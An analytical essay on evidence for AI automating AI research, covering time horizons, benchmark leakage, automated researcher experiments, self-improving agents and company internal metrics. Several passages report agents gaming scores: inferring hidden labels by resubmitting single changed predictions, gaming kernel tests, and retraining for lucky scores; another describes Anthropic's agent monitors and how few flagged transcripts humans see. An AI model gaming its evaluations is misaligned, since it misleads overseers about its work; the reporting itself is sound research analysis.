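Each doubling of the time horizon may not be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, then rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The jump from GPT-4 to o1 fell mostly in the flat region, so it probably looks more impressive on METR's chart than it was. Later growth has not had this advantage.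 Anyone who extends a straight line on the chart to 2028 is also assuming that month-long tasks are no harder, relative to their length, than day-long ones.

The horizon also varies between kinds of work. METR (2026) found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen, partly because models interpreted images poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. AI R&D includes tasks unlike any in METR's suite, and the horizon for those could be much shorter.

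### Time budgets and training speed

In 2024, Wijk and colleagues compared how much human experts and AI agents gain from extra time, using RE-Bench, a set of open-ended research engineering tasks that later became part of METR's suite. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents quickly found an improvement and then got stuck, while the experts kept making progress.

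The 2026 time horizons suggest that agents have moved well past the point where people overtook them in 2024, at least on tasks with a definite end. Results are weaker on PostTrainBench, which tests open-ended work where an agent must decide for itself when to stop. Opus 4.5 made little progress after the first five hours, though GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to the ten-hour limit. When Rank and colleagues allowed twenty hours, agents often stopped before ten. The models were from late 2025, so the problem may have shrunk since.

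By November 2026, METR was running this kind of contest between human-AI pairs. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), it randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 to speed up a fine-tuning script.

Anthropic has given its models a similar speed test at each release. Claude receives code that trains a small language model on ordinary processors, rather than the specialised chips that companies use for large ones, and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. The last column below shows how long a 100-minute training run would take after each speedup.

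| Who | Average speedup | A 100-minute run would take |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 2.9× | 34 minutes |
| A skilled person, in 4 to 8 hours | 4× | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 16.5× | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 30× | 3.3 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 52× | 1.9 minutes |

A 52-fold speedup on this test does not mean that Claude could train the next Claude 52 times faster. Anthropic warns against treating it as a real-world speedup, because the multiple depends on how much the starting code can be improved. Slow code can easily become many times faster, whereas AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's well-tuned training by only 1%. Training a small model also avoids one of the main difficulties of frontier training, keeping thousands of chips supplied with data and in step with one another.

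Speedup multiples also exaggerate the later gains. On a task that originally took 100 minutes, going from 2.9× to 16.5× saves 28 minutes, while going from 30× to 52× saves less than a minute and a half, even though the multiple rises by more.

Comparing the models with one another is more informative, since they all started from the same code. Within a year, they went from slightly below the human benchmark to far above it. Anthropic describes the human figure as what a skilled researcher would need, which sounds more like an estimate than the result of a trial. The figure also covers less than a working day, so it can't show how fast the code would be after a specialist had spent a month on it. But the margin is so wide that a moderate error in the human figure would hardly affect the narrower claim that Claude can do this kind of optimisation faster than a person.

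### Leaked answers and clean tasks

A model can do well on a benchmark because its training data contained the answers. SWE-bench uses public code, and people discuss old Kaggle contests online. AI companies disclose little about their training data, so outsiders can rarely check. The effect of a known leak on scores also varies, because later training can amplify or weaken it, as *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) explains.

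Test problems can also leak into training data through an intermediate source. On PostTrainBench, Opus 4.6 used a public collection of coding exercises that contained problems derived from HumanEval, the coding test its model was supposed to improve on. Anyone training a frontier model on billions of web pages could easily do the same without noticing.

METR keeps some of its tasks private, which reduces the risk of leakage but doesn't remove it. The post *How to game the METR plot* points out that the 2025 results depended heavily on 14 tasks between one and four hours long. Their topics were public, so a company could train its models on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. A reply to the post argues that this might distort the latest scores but could hardly account for six years of steady growth, or for similar trends in other sets of tasks. The reply seems right, because leakage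 is a poor explanation for a rise from 2% to 94%, though it is a good reason to distrust a five-point lead of one model over another.

A more serious limitation is that benchmark tasks come with complete instructions and a definite test of success, while an engineer at an AI company often has neither. In METR's experiments, agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

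SWE-bench has the same weakness. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that software maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because the code was of poor quality or ignored the project's conventions. At that rate, a model that scores 94% would produce an acceptable fix less than half the time. The newest models may well write better code, but SWE-bench can't measure the improvement because scores are already near the maximum.

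Benchmarks also leave out most of the "decide" phase of AI R&D. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) add in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that it is unclear how much more productive a higher score makes a real team. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI graded six recent models by hand on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, including the two top models on its benchmark index.

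## Experiments in which AI carries out the research itself

In 2026, several groups gave AI agents open research problems. The agents had a way to score ideas and plenty of computing time, and they decided which experiments to run. In most benchmarks, by contrast, someone has already chosen the task and knows roughly what a good answer looks like.

How much such an experiment shows depends on what the agent was improving. A harness is ordinary code, so an agent can rewrite and test it quickly. Training a small model takes minutes or hours on a single chip. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips for weeks or months, and nobody can afford to try hundreds of versions. Success at improving one of these is weak evidence that an agent could improve the others. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) lists five things an AI system could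 learn to change about itself: its weights (the adjustable numbers in its network), its training data, its training objective, its architecture and its code. The paper calls a system that improves all five a "currently theoretical vision".

### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers study a small-scale version of this problem, in which a weak model supervises a strong one. The weak model labels a set of training examples, getting some of them wrong, and the strong model trains on those labels. The goal is for the strong model to learn the intended task and outperform the weak model, rather than just copy its mistakes.

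Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Both models were small, with about half a billion weights in the teacher and four billion in the student, so each training run took less than two hours. Wen and colleagues scored every method by how much of the gap between the two models it recovered:

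gap recovered = (result − weak baseline) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak baseline)

The weak baseline is the teacher's own accuracy, and the strong ceiling is the student's accuracy when trained on correct labels. In a hypothetical case where the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that learns from the teacher and reaches 70% has recovered half the gap, since (70 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.5.

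Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best method recovered 23% of the gap. In the invented example, the student would then be right 64.6% of the time. The agents worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97% of the gap, which would make the student right 79.4% of the time. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The agents came up with hypotheses, wrote the code, trained the models, and shared results on a forum. One of their methods estimates how often the teacher is wrong on each kind of example, combines the teacher's labels with the strong model's predictions, and trains the student on the corrected labels. It then repeats this with the improved student's predictions. An experienced researcher could have thought of this method, but Wen and colleagues say that agents also succeeded in directions the team had expected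 to fail.

The comparison with people was uneven. The researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. At eight hours a day, two people working for seven days would have put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked, so they were choosing methods by their scores on the final test, which probably inflated the 97%.

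Results on new data are more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study published in April, reports that the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics problems and 47% on coding problems, still double the coding result of the best human-tuned method. The agents' second-best method recovered 75% on mathematics but made the student worse on coding.

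Wen and colleagues also tested one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. Accuracy rose by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full write-up identifies it as the label-correcting method above, which had recovered 78% of the gap in the original experiment. The study therefore has no evidence that the agents' methods work on large models, but the trial is only weak evidence that they fail, because it covered one idea and one simple way of getting a judgment from the model.

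People also made the most important decisions. They chose the problem and the measure of success, and Anthropic says it deliberately picked a problem "unusually well-suited to automation". They also gave each agent a different, vague starting point, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. Without these hints, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and finished at a little under three times the human score, which closed less than 70% of the gap. The hints therefore accounted for more than a quarter of the gap. More detailed direction made the results worse. When agents had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing, they couldn't first run a small experiment to see whether an idea was worth pursuing.

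The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, and ignored the teacher. Others changed a single prediction, resubmitted, and worked out the correct label from whether the score rose. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

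### Karpathy's autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published a much simpler research loop, *autoresearch*, in March 2026 (Karpathy, 2026). It needs one Nvidia chip and three files. A person writes the first file, which contains instructions for the agent in plain English. The second contains the code for a small language model and its training, and the agent may change anything in it. The third, which the agent may not change, prepares the data and measures the results.

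The agent edits the training code, trains the model for exactly five minutes, and checks the score. If the score has improved, it keeps the edit. Otherwise it discards the edit and tries something else. This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night.

The score is the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of text it hasn't seen, so a lower score means better prediction. It doesn't depend on the size of the model's vocabulary (the set of text pieces it works with), so scores stay comparable when the agent changes the model's design.

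Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy left an agent running for two days, in which it carried out 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, that model trained 11% faster. This suggests that at least some of the improvements were real. Out of 700 attempts, some will look good by chance, but those would have been unlikely to help a different model. However, the larger model was still small, and the five-minute limit on each experiment favours changes that help early in training, some of which could be useless in a run that lasts for months.

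Autoresearch automates a large part of the research cycle on a small scale, but it isn't a self-improvement loop, because the agent improves a small model rather than the much more capable model that does the research.

### Agents that rewrite their own software

To improve itself, an agent has to change some part of itself, and the easiest part to change is the harness, the software around the model. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change would be an improvement. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so newer systems make the change and test the result.

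*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) introduced one of the best-known examples, a system that keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round, the system uses scores on programming tasks to help pick parents from the archive, and each parent modifies its own code to produce a new agent. The rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive never change, so the system can't improve how it searches. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes several related systems, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent by how well its descendants perform.

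Testing every new agent on many tasks is slow, and it favors agents that are good at those particular tasks. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system meant to improve coding agents without this testing. A language model reads the agent's code, proposes seven improvements, each aimed at a specific weakness, and builds each one into a separate copy of the agent. Simple scripts check that the copies run. The model then reads the working copies, decides which changes fit together, and writes a new agent that combines them. In one case, one copy could read the full output of a command, another could tell whether the command had failed, and the combined agent could do both.

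Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the two Gödel machines. All three started from the same agent and used the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which stayed unchanged.

| System | SWE-bench Pro (60 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Test attempts during the search | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | 43 hours | $45 |
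| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | 16 hours | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | 5 hours | $8 |

The Gödel machines took their final test on the same 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks they had used to guide their search. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained almost 27 points on those tasks but nothing on the other two benchmarks. If Ren and colleagues had tested it only on SWE-bench Pro, it would have seemed to have become much better at programming. The contrast was smaller with another language model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, where both Gödel machines gained 6 points on SWE-bench Verified. ELITE's advantage on the other benchmarks is more convincing than any score on the 60 tasks, though each comparison uses at most three runs.

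ELITE still needed its basic checks. When Ren and colleagues removed them, the final agent scored 59.4% on SWE-bench Pro, slightly worse than the starting agent. People also had to test the finished agents, because ELITE had no way to measure its progress.

AIDE², from the startup Weco AI, comes closer to AI R&D because it rewrites an agent that does machine-learning research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as two loops. In the inner loop, the research agent receives code, a score to improve, and a fixed dollar budget, and edits the code until the budget runs out. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent and keeps the new version if it scores better on a set of AI research tasks. The fixed budget stops a new version from winning just by spending more. The final grade uses data that the research agent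 never sees, which makes it harder to win by exploiting the visible score.

Over eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by Weco's production agent, which the company's engineers had developed over two years. The final agent also matched or beat the production agent on four benchmarks not used in the search, including one on weather forecasting, which the original tasks did not cover. The starting agent was deliberately basic, so some of the gains may have been easy to make.

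Many of the changes were sensible engineering. The starting agent put the full history of its work into every prompt, while the final agent used a short summary, which made prompts 7 to 50 times shorter depending on the benchmark. The final agent also divided its effort among five strategies instead of always refining its best solution so far. Other changes had no effect. For example, a rule meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck never altered a choice when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it. They say it is unclear which parts of the final agent produce the gains.

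Srikanth and colleagues also checked whether the agents had become better at gaming their scores. On 38 kernel tests, the share in which the agent gamed the score fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the production agent. The fall is encouraging, but the agent gamed the score in only three fewer tests than the production agent did.

### Models that edit their own weights

Changing the harness does not change the model's weights. In two studies from November 2026, language models chose changes to their own weights without using gradient descent. Training normally uses this algorithm to calculate how to adjust each weight to reduce the model's errors.

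Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave a Qwen model with 27 billion weights its graded answers to practice mathematics problems, access to its own weights, and a limited number of test runs. One of the available edits was

new W = W − α·u·uᵀ·W,

where W is a table of weights, u is a pattern in the model's internal activity, and α is a number that sets how strongly to suppress the pattern. If α is 0.5, the edit halves how much W contributes to that pattern and leaves the rest of its output alone. The hard part is finding a pattern that does more harm than good. A natural candidate is the difference between the model's average activity on problems it gets wrong and on problems it gets right.

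The best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points on 490 new problems. Part of the gain may have come from the edited model running out of space less often. The original model sometimes repeated itself until it ran out, in one case writing the same sentence 549 times. Fixing this is useful, but it doesn't show that the model learned any new mathematics. Smaller models in the same family failed at the task. The one with 9 billion weights submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

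Zhang and Li (2026) made the process repeat in *Recursive Self-Editing*. In their system, SelfWrite, eight sessions of the current model each write one edit. The system tests all eight edits on 500 problems that the model can't see and merges the best one into the weights if it helps. The edited model then writes the next round of edits.

### Gains over repeated rounds

I. J. Good's intelligence explosion requires each improved system to be better at making further improvements. Most of these experiments can't test this, because the improved system doesn't do the next round of improving.

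| System | What changes | What makes the next change | Results over successive rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE² | A research agent's code | Weco's production agent | 7 of 99 rewrites kept; grade up from 0.703 to 0.778 |
| ELITE | A coding agent's code | The same language model throughout | In one run, 60.0% at the start, 81.7% after the first accepted change, 86.7% after the fifth |
| Fan and colleagues | A model's weights | The original, unedited model | Three edits submitted in eight sessions; the best added 6.6 points |
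| SelfWrite | A model's weights | The edited model | Gains of 1.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 and 0 points |

Each of Fan and colleagues' eight sessions began with the original weights, and the final edit did not build on the earlier ones. The model withdrew its edit in five sessions. Fan and colleagues write that accuracy "only rises" over the sessions, but trying eight times and keeping the best result would produce the same rising line.

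SelfWrite has the most complete loop, but its gains shrank over the five rounds. The third round's improvement of 0.1 points was two more correct answers out of 2,000, and the fifth round found no improvement. Picking the best of eight edits by their scores on the same 500 problems also favours edits that scored well by luck. On a separate set of problems, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75% over the five rounds, a small gain that may also be partly luck.

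In the ELITE run, the first accepted change produced about four-fifths of the total gain, and performance fell twice. Gains continued for longer when Ren and colleagues started from an established harness running on Claude Opus 5.5. The score rose from 71.7% to 73.3% after the first accepted change, 80.0% after the third and 83.3% after the sixth. Early diminishing returns are therefore not inevitable, but six accepted changes in ten rounds are too few to show where the gains would stop.

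Srikanth and colleagues tested directly whether an improved agent is better at improving agents. They put the version of AIDE² from about halfway through the run in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the production agent in the same role. Each got three runs of 50 rewrites. The average final grades were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the production agent. The improved agent got close to its final grade in about half as many steps. However, Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs too few to draw a conclusion, and say that enough runs to settle the question would be prohibitively expensive.

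Most of that expense comes from checking. In AIDE², testing a rewrite cost far more than proposing it, so Srikanth and colleagues used a cheap model to run the tests and an expensive one to propose rewrites. Huxiu (虎嗅) reports that research on what it calls the "RSI Tax" put verification at 75% to 94% of the cost of self-improvement. Better ideas would reduce the number of tests a loop needs, but each test would cost as much as before. The problem gets worse with larger models, because properly testing a change to how a frontier model trains may require a long, costly training run.

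### From small models to frontier models

Clark expects smaller models to train their own successors before frontier models do, because frontier models cost far more and depend on the work of many people. In the published experiment closest to frontier training, an agent did part of the post-training of a frontier model.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to look for training methods that would make small models less prone to ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents tried each method with about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

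Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten behaviours, with up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the researchers' proposals every time. But the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents' methods may also have impaired the trained models' ability to follow detailed instructions, which declined in all ten cases. The check for lost abilities was too coarse to reject a drop of less than about 11 points.

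Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, a lower rate than the April study might have suggested, perhaps because a monitor had to approve the code for each method before training. Most of the 39 involved retraining the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance.

They then gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data. Training on the best set, which contained only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full safety training, closed 72%.

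A weaker model had thus done useful post-training on a stronger one, at frontier scale. But people had already pre-trained Opus and given it some initial safety training, and Sonnet could only write training data, not change the training method. The comparison with the released model also favors Sonnet, because its score came from Petri, a tool that simulates difficult conversations and has another model judge the responses, and Sonnet had spent the 60 hours choosing data that led to good Petri scores. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would last through the extensive reinforcement learning used to train a frontier model.

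## What AI companies' own records show

Experiments like these test what agents can do with problems that researchers picked for them, so they don't show how much of a company's everyday research is now done by agents. Nearly all the evidence on that comes from the companies themselves. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both published internal figures, including counts of code, spending on agents, success rates and ratings of how much of each task AI does. The companies seem unlikely to have made these figures up, since many employees could contradict them. The bigger risk is that a figure measures something narrower than readers assume.

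### Lines of code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, or accepted into the shared code that the company runs. This count excludes drafts that engineers throw away. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code.

Software traces the merged lines of code to their origin. Anthropic says this method underestimates Claude's share, because it misses some of Claude's lines and because the lines not credited to Claude include some generated by ordinary programs rather than written by people. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but their figure also includes scripts and experimental code.

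The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Together with Claude's share of merged code, this increase implies that most of Claude's code is extra. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and 800 in mid-2026, with Claude writing 640 of them. At most 100 of Claude's lines replace code the engineer used to write, so at least 540 are code the engineer would not have had time to write before.

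The value of the extra code depends on what it does. Some of it is work that Anthropic wanted but could never spare people for, like the 800 error fixes in April. Some may be a tool that saves one person ten minutes, or a solution that is longer than it needs to be.

A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code. That is far below the tenfold gain from a naive calculation, which assumes only that each engineer would write a tenth of the code. The post's reason is that AI lets people "cheaply generate lots of very low value code". Engineers also do much besides writing code, which a code count leaves out.

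Anthropic largely agrees, calling the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The median researcher in its March 2026 survey guessed at a fourfold gain. The company also says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, which removes one reason for them to pad their code.

A line count also doesn't measure the code's quality. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was harder to understand and build on than people's code in late 2025 and about equal by spring 2026, though not all agree. Anthropic also ran its automated Claude reviewer over past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat website. But Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless changes the reviewer would also have flagged, and a reviewer can catch more bugs by flagging more changes.

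#### Google's count

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In April 2025 he said that well over 30% of the company's code involved AI suggestions that people had accepted. Both figures predate the agents of 2026, so Google's current share is probably much higher.

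Google's figure for the end of 2024 is far higher than Anthropic's, probably because the two companies were counting different things. A company that makes coding models is unlikely to have used AI so much less than Google did. An editor that completes an engineer's lines can record every suggestion the engineer accepts. Anthropic's staff were copying snippets out of chatbots at the time, and software that traces authorship could easily count a pasted snippet as typed by the engineer.

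A company's share can show a trend if the company keeps counting the same way, but comparing shares between companies is close to meaningless unless they publish their methods.

### Success rates, with Claude as the judge

Anthropic also tracks whether Claude does what the company's staff ask. A Claude model reads the record of each Claude Code session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly completed the user's tasks without correction. Anthropic reports the results separately for trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended tasks. The success rate on open-ended tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026.

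The definition becomes less reliable as people come to trust Claude. If an engineer asks why a training run is slow, gets a plausible but wrong explanation, and moves on, the session looks like a success because nobody corrected Claude. In 2025 the same engineer might have checked the explanation and objected. If staff now read Claude's work less carefully, the measured success rate could rise without any improvement in the work.

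Using Claude as the judge adds to the problem, because a judge from the same family of models may accept the same wrong explanation. Anthropic could test this by having engineers who know how the sessions turned out grade a random sample of them from scratch.

The rates could also understate the improvement, because people who trust an agent more tend to give it harder problems. Some of May's open-ended tasks may have been ones that nobody would have tried to delegate six months earlier. Anthropic warns that changes in workload affect the rates in the short term. Still, inattentive users and a lenient judge probably don't fully explain a rise from a quarter to three-quarters, especially since independent benchmarks improved rapidly over the same months.

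### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Code counts and session records cover only the work that people bring to Claude. On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published an index meant to cover AI R&D at the company as a whole, including work that people still do alone. It uses Epoch AI's automation levels. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built it:

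1. Anthropic took a sample of internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and extracted about 15,000 tasks involved in developing its models.
2. It grouped the tasks into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Of these, 378 are the most specific, with an average of about 40 tasks each, and the other 164 are broader headings.
3. Claude investigated how staff carry out the tasks and how much AI contributes.
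4. A separate Claude model used the findings to assign automation levels.

In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the work (level 4), up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated on or led over 90% of the work, so roughly two-thirds was at level 3. None was at level 5.

To check Claude's ratings, Anthropic compared them with those of its staff. Claude agreed with staff 59% of the time, while pairs of staff agreed with each other only 35% of the time. This is only limited evidence that Claude is the better judge, because a rater can agree with people more often than they agree with one another just by giving common answers.

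Suppose staff rate half of all tasks at level 3, 30% at level 4, 15% at level 2 and 5% at level 1, but their ratings have nothing to do with the tasks. Two people would then agree

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 36.5%

of the time. A program that always answered "level 3" would agree with each of them 50% of the time while knowing nothing about the work. Claude did somewhat better than this imaginary program, so its ratings probably contain some real information, but the 59% doesn't show that they are accurate.

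The low agreement among staff is the more important result. If two people at the same company usually disagree about how automated a task is, the definitions leave a lot of room for interpretation. The 26% depends heavily on where raters draw the line between levels 3 and 4.

The increase since February is more reliable than the 26% itself, because a rater that consistently scored too high would have inflated both figures. But the increase may exaggerate how much the work changed. If many tasks were just short of level 4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have raised a quarter of them to that level. The list of tasks also comes from July, so it may leave out kinds of work that people did in February but had stopped doing by July.

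#### Who watches the agents

Anthropic published figures on oversight alongside the index. IT之家 reports that one monitoring system inspects agents' actions before they happen and can block or change them. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026 and found that the system had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in the month. A second system reads transcripts afterwards and marks about 100,000 a week for further checks, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority.

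People therefore see about one in 2,000 of the transcripts that the software has marked. Software does nearly all the routine checking of agents at Anthropic, and people depend on it to find the cases they need to see. Sending the worst cases to people is a sensible use of their time, since no company could have staff read everything that agents do at this scale. The low rate of blocked actions could mean either that agents rarely try anything dangerous or that the monitor misses much of what they try.

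Anthropic's third measurement, which covers one week in July, is how it divides computing power between AI R&D and safety research. The company warns that the split is a poor guide to how much effort goes into safety, because safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models.

### OpenAI's "research intern"

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. On 6 September 2026, it announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the goal. OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

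This definition is easier to meet than the name might suggest. It sets no minimum success rate, and "under human direction" allows any amount of help. It also leaves people to define the task, which is often the hard part of research. A system could qualify while working at level 3 on Epoch's scale.

OpenAI had an AI agent read records of researchers' sessions, decide whether each task succeeded, and estimate how long it would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. But over half of the successful tasks that the agent estimated would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, so researchers deserve part of the credit for many of these successes. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, because a human intern would need help too.

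OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the AI judge couldn't determine. That is reasonable for a chart, but the remaining tasks are probably unrepresentative. It is harder to tell whether an explanation for a strange result is right than whether a program runs, so the excluded tasks may well be the ones closest to real research.

In November, OpenAI published a second set of figures. When researchers gave agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents finished 46% of them, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, adds that the agents did so without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

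The 46% is much lower than METR's latest time horizons would suggest. METR found that recent models could finish about half of its tasks that take people a working week. At OpenAI, agents finished about half of the tasks that take a few hours, which is less than a tenth as long. Part of the gap is probably because METR measures task length by timing people new to the tasks, and because real work at OpenAI is messier. OpenAI's figure seems more relevant for predicting how soon agents could run its research, though its researchers chose which tasks to delegate and an AI estimated how long the tasks would take.

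### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the median active user in the company's research department generated 56 times as much text with OpenAI's tools in June 2026 as in November 2025. Engineers' use rose 27-fold over the same period, though they were already further along in adopting agents at the start.

By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, and one in ten was using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those amounts come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a year. Udinmwen reports that by November some researchers were reaching $23,000 a day. These figures are based on the prices OpenAI charges its customers, so they probably overstate what the usage costs the company. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including project managers and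 people who maintain infrastructure.

The most quoted figure from September is that OpenAI's research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. A workday here means eight hours, so

3.1 × 8 = 24.8 hours

of agent running time for each day that a person works. That is about the same as each researcher keeping one agent running around the clock. Until June, the agents' total running time had been less than the total human working time.

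Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that the figure measures how long agents run, not discoveries or successful experiments. It therefore doesn't show that OpenAI has quadrupled its research staff. In an hour, an agent could fix a bug that would have taken a person all day, or make no progress until someone stopped it. If OpenAI switched to agents that did the same work at half the speed, the figure would double.

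Individual use also varies widely around the average. In June, users at the 99th percentile across the company were already generating more than 60 hours of agent work per day by running several agents at once.

OpenAI sells the agents, so it has a commercial reason to publish such numbers. The Next Web notes that no independent party has verified the usage figures, and that OpenAI doesn't say whether it encourages staff to use its tools. OpenAI's employees also have much freer access to agents than most customers do, so they may use agents for many tasks that wouldn't be worth the listed price.

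#### Experiments and requests for help

The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. Experiment counts are a more direct measure of research than token use. But OpenAI acknowledges that its computing power also grew significantly over this period, and researchers with more chips would run more experiments even without agents. Agents also make it easy to run experiments that nobody would have bothered with before.

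Some of the most convincing evidence is a drop in requests for help at OpenAI, which nobody designed as a measure of AI's usefulness. Researchers there now post less often in the internal channel where they ask other teams for technical help. Attendance also fell at several teams' office hours for people with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. As far as OpenAI knows, the questions haven't moved to another channel run by people. Staff have little reason to ask for less help just to make AI look good, so it seems likely that agents are answering many of these questions. This removes a common source of delay, but the questions are mostly about how to get experiments to run, rather than which experiments to run.

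OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using the six phases of Epoch's task list. In January, most of that output was code for research and infrastructure. Every category had grown by August, with large increases in technical help and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. That share would be small even if agents did a lot of planning, because a decision to drop a project can be written in one sentence, while the code to build one takes thousands of lines. OpenAI says people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

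### What the companies keep back

Companies decide which of these figures to publish and when. Toner and colleagues write that the evidence on AI R&D automation depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases". Companies may exaggerate the pace of automation to impress investors and customers, or understate it to avoid alarming governments or helping competitors.

In one case where an outsider could compare a public statement with the private version, the public one appears to have been an understatement. In August 2026, Anthropic's public risk report said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version of the report while assessing the company. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, and although Anthropic thought this more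 likely too high than too low, it considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. Using numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

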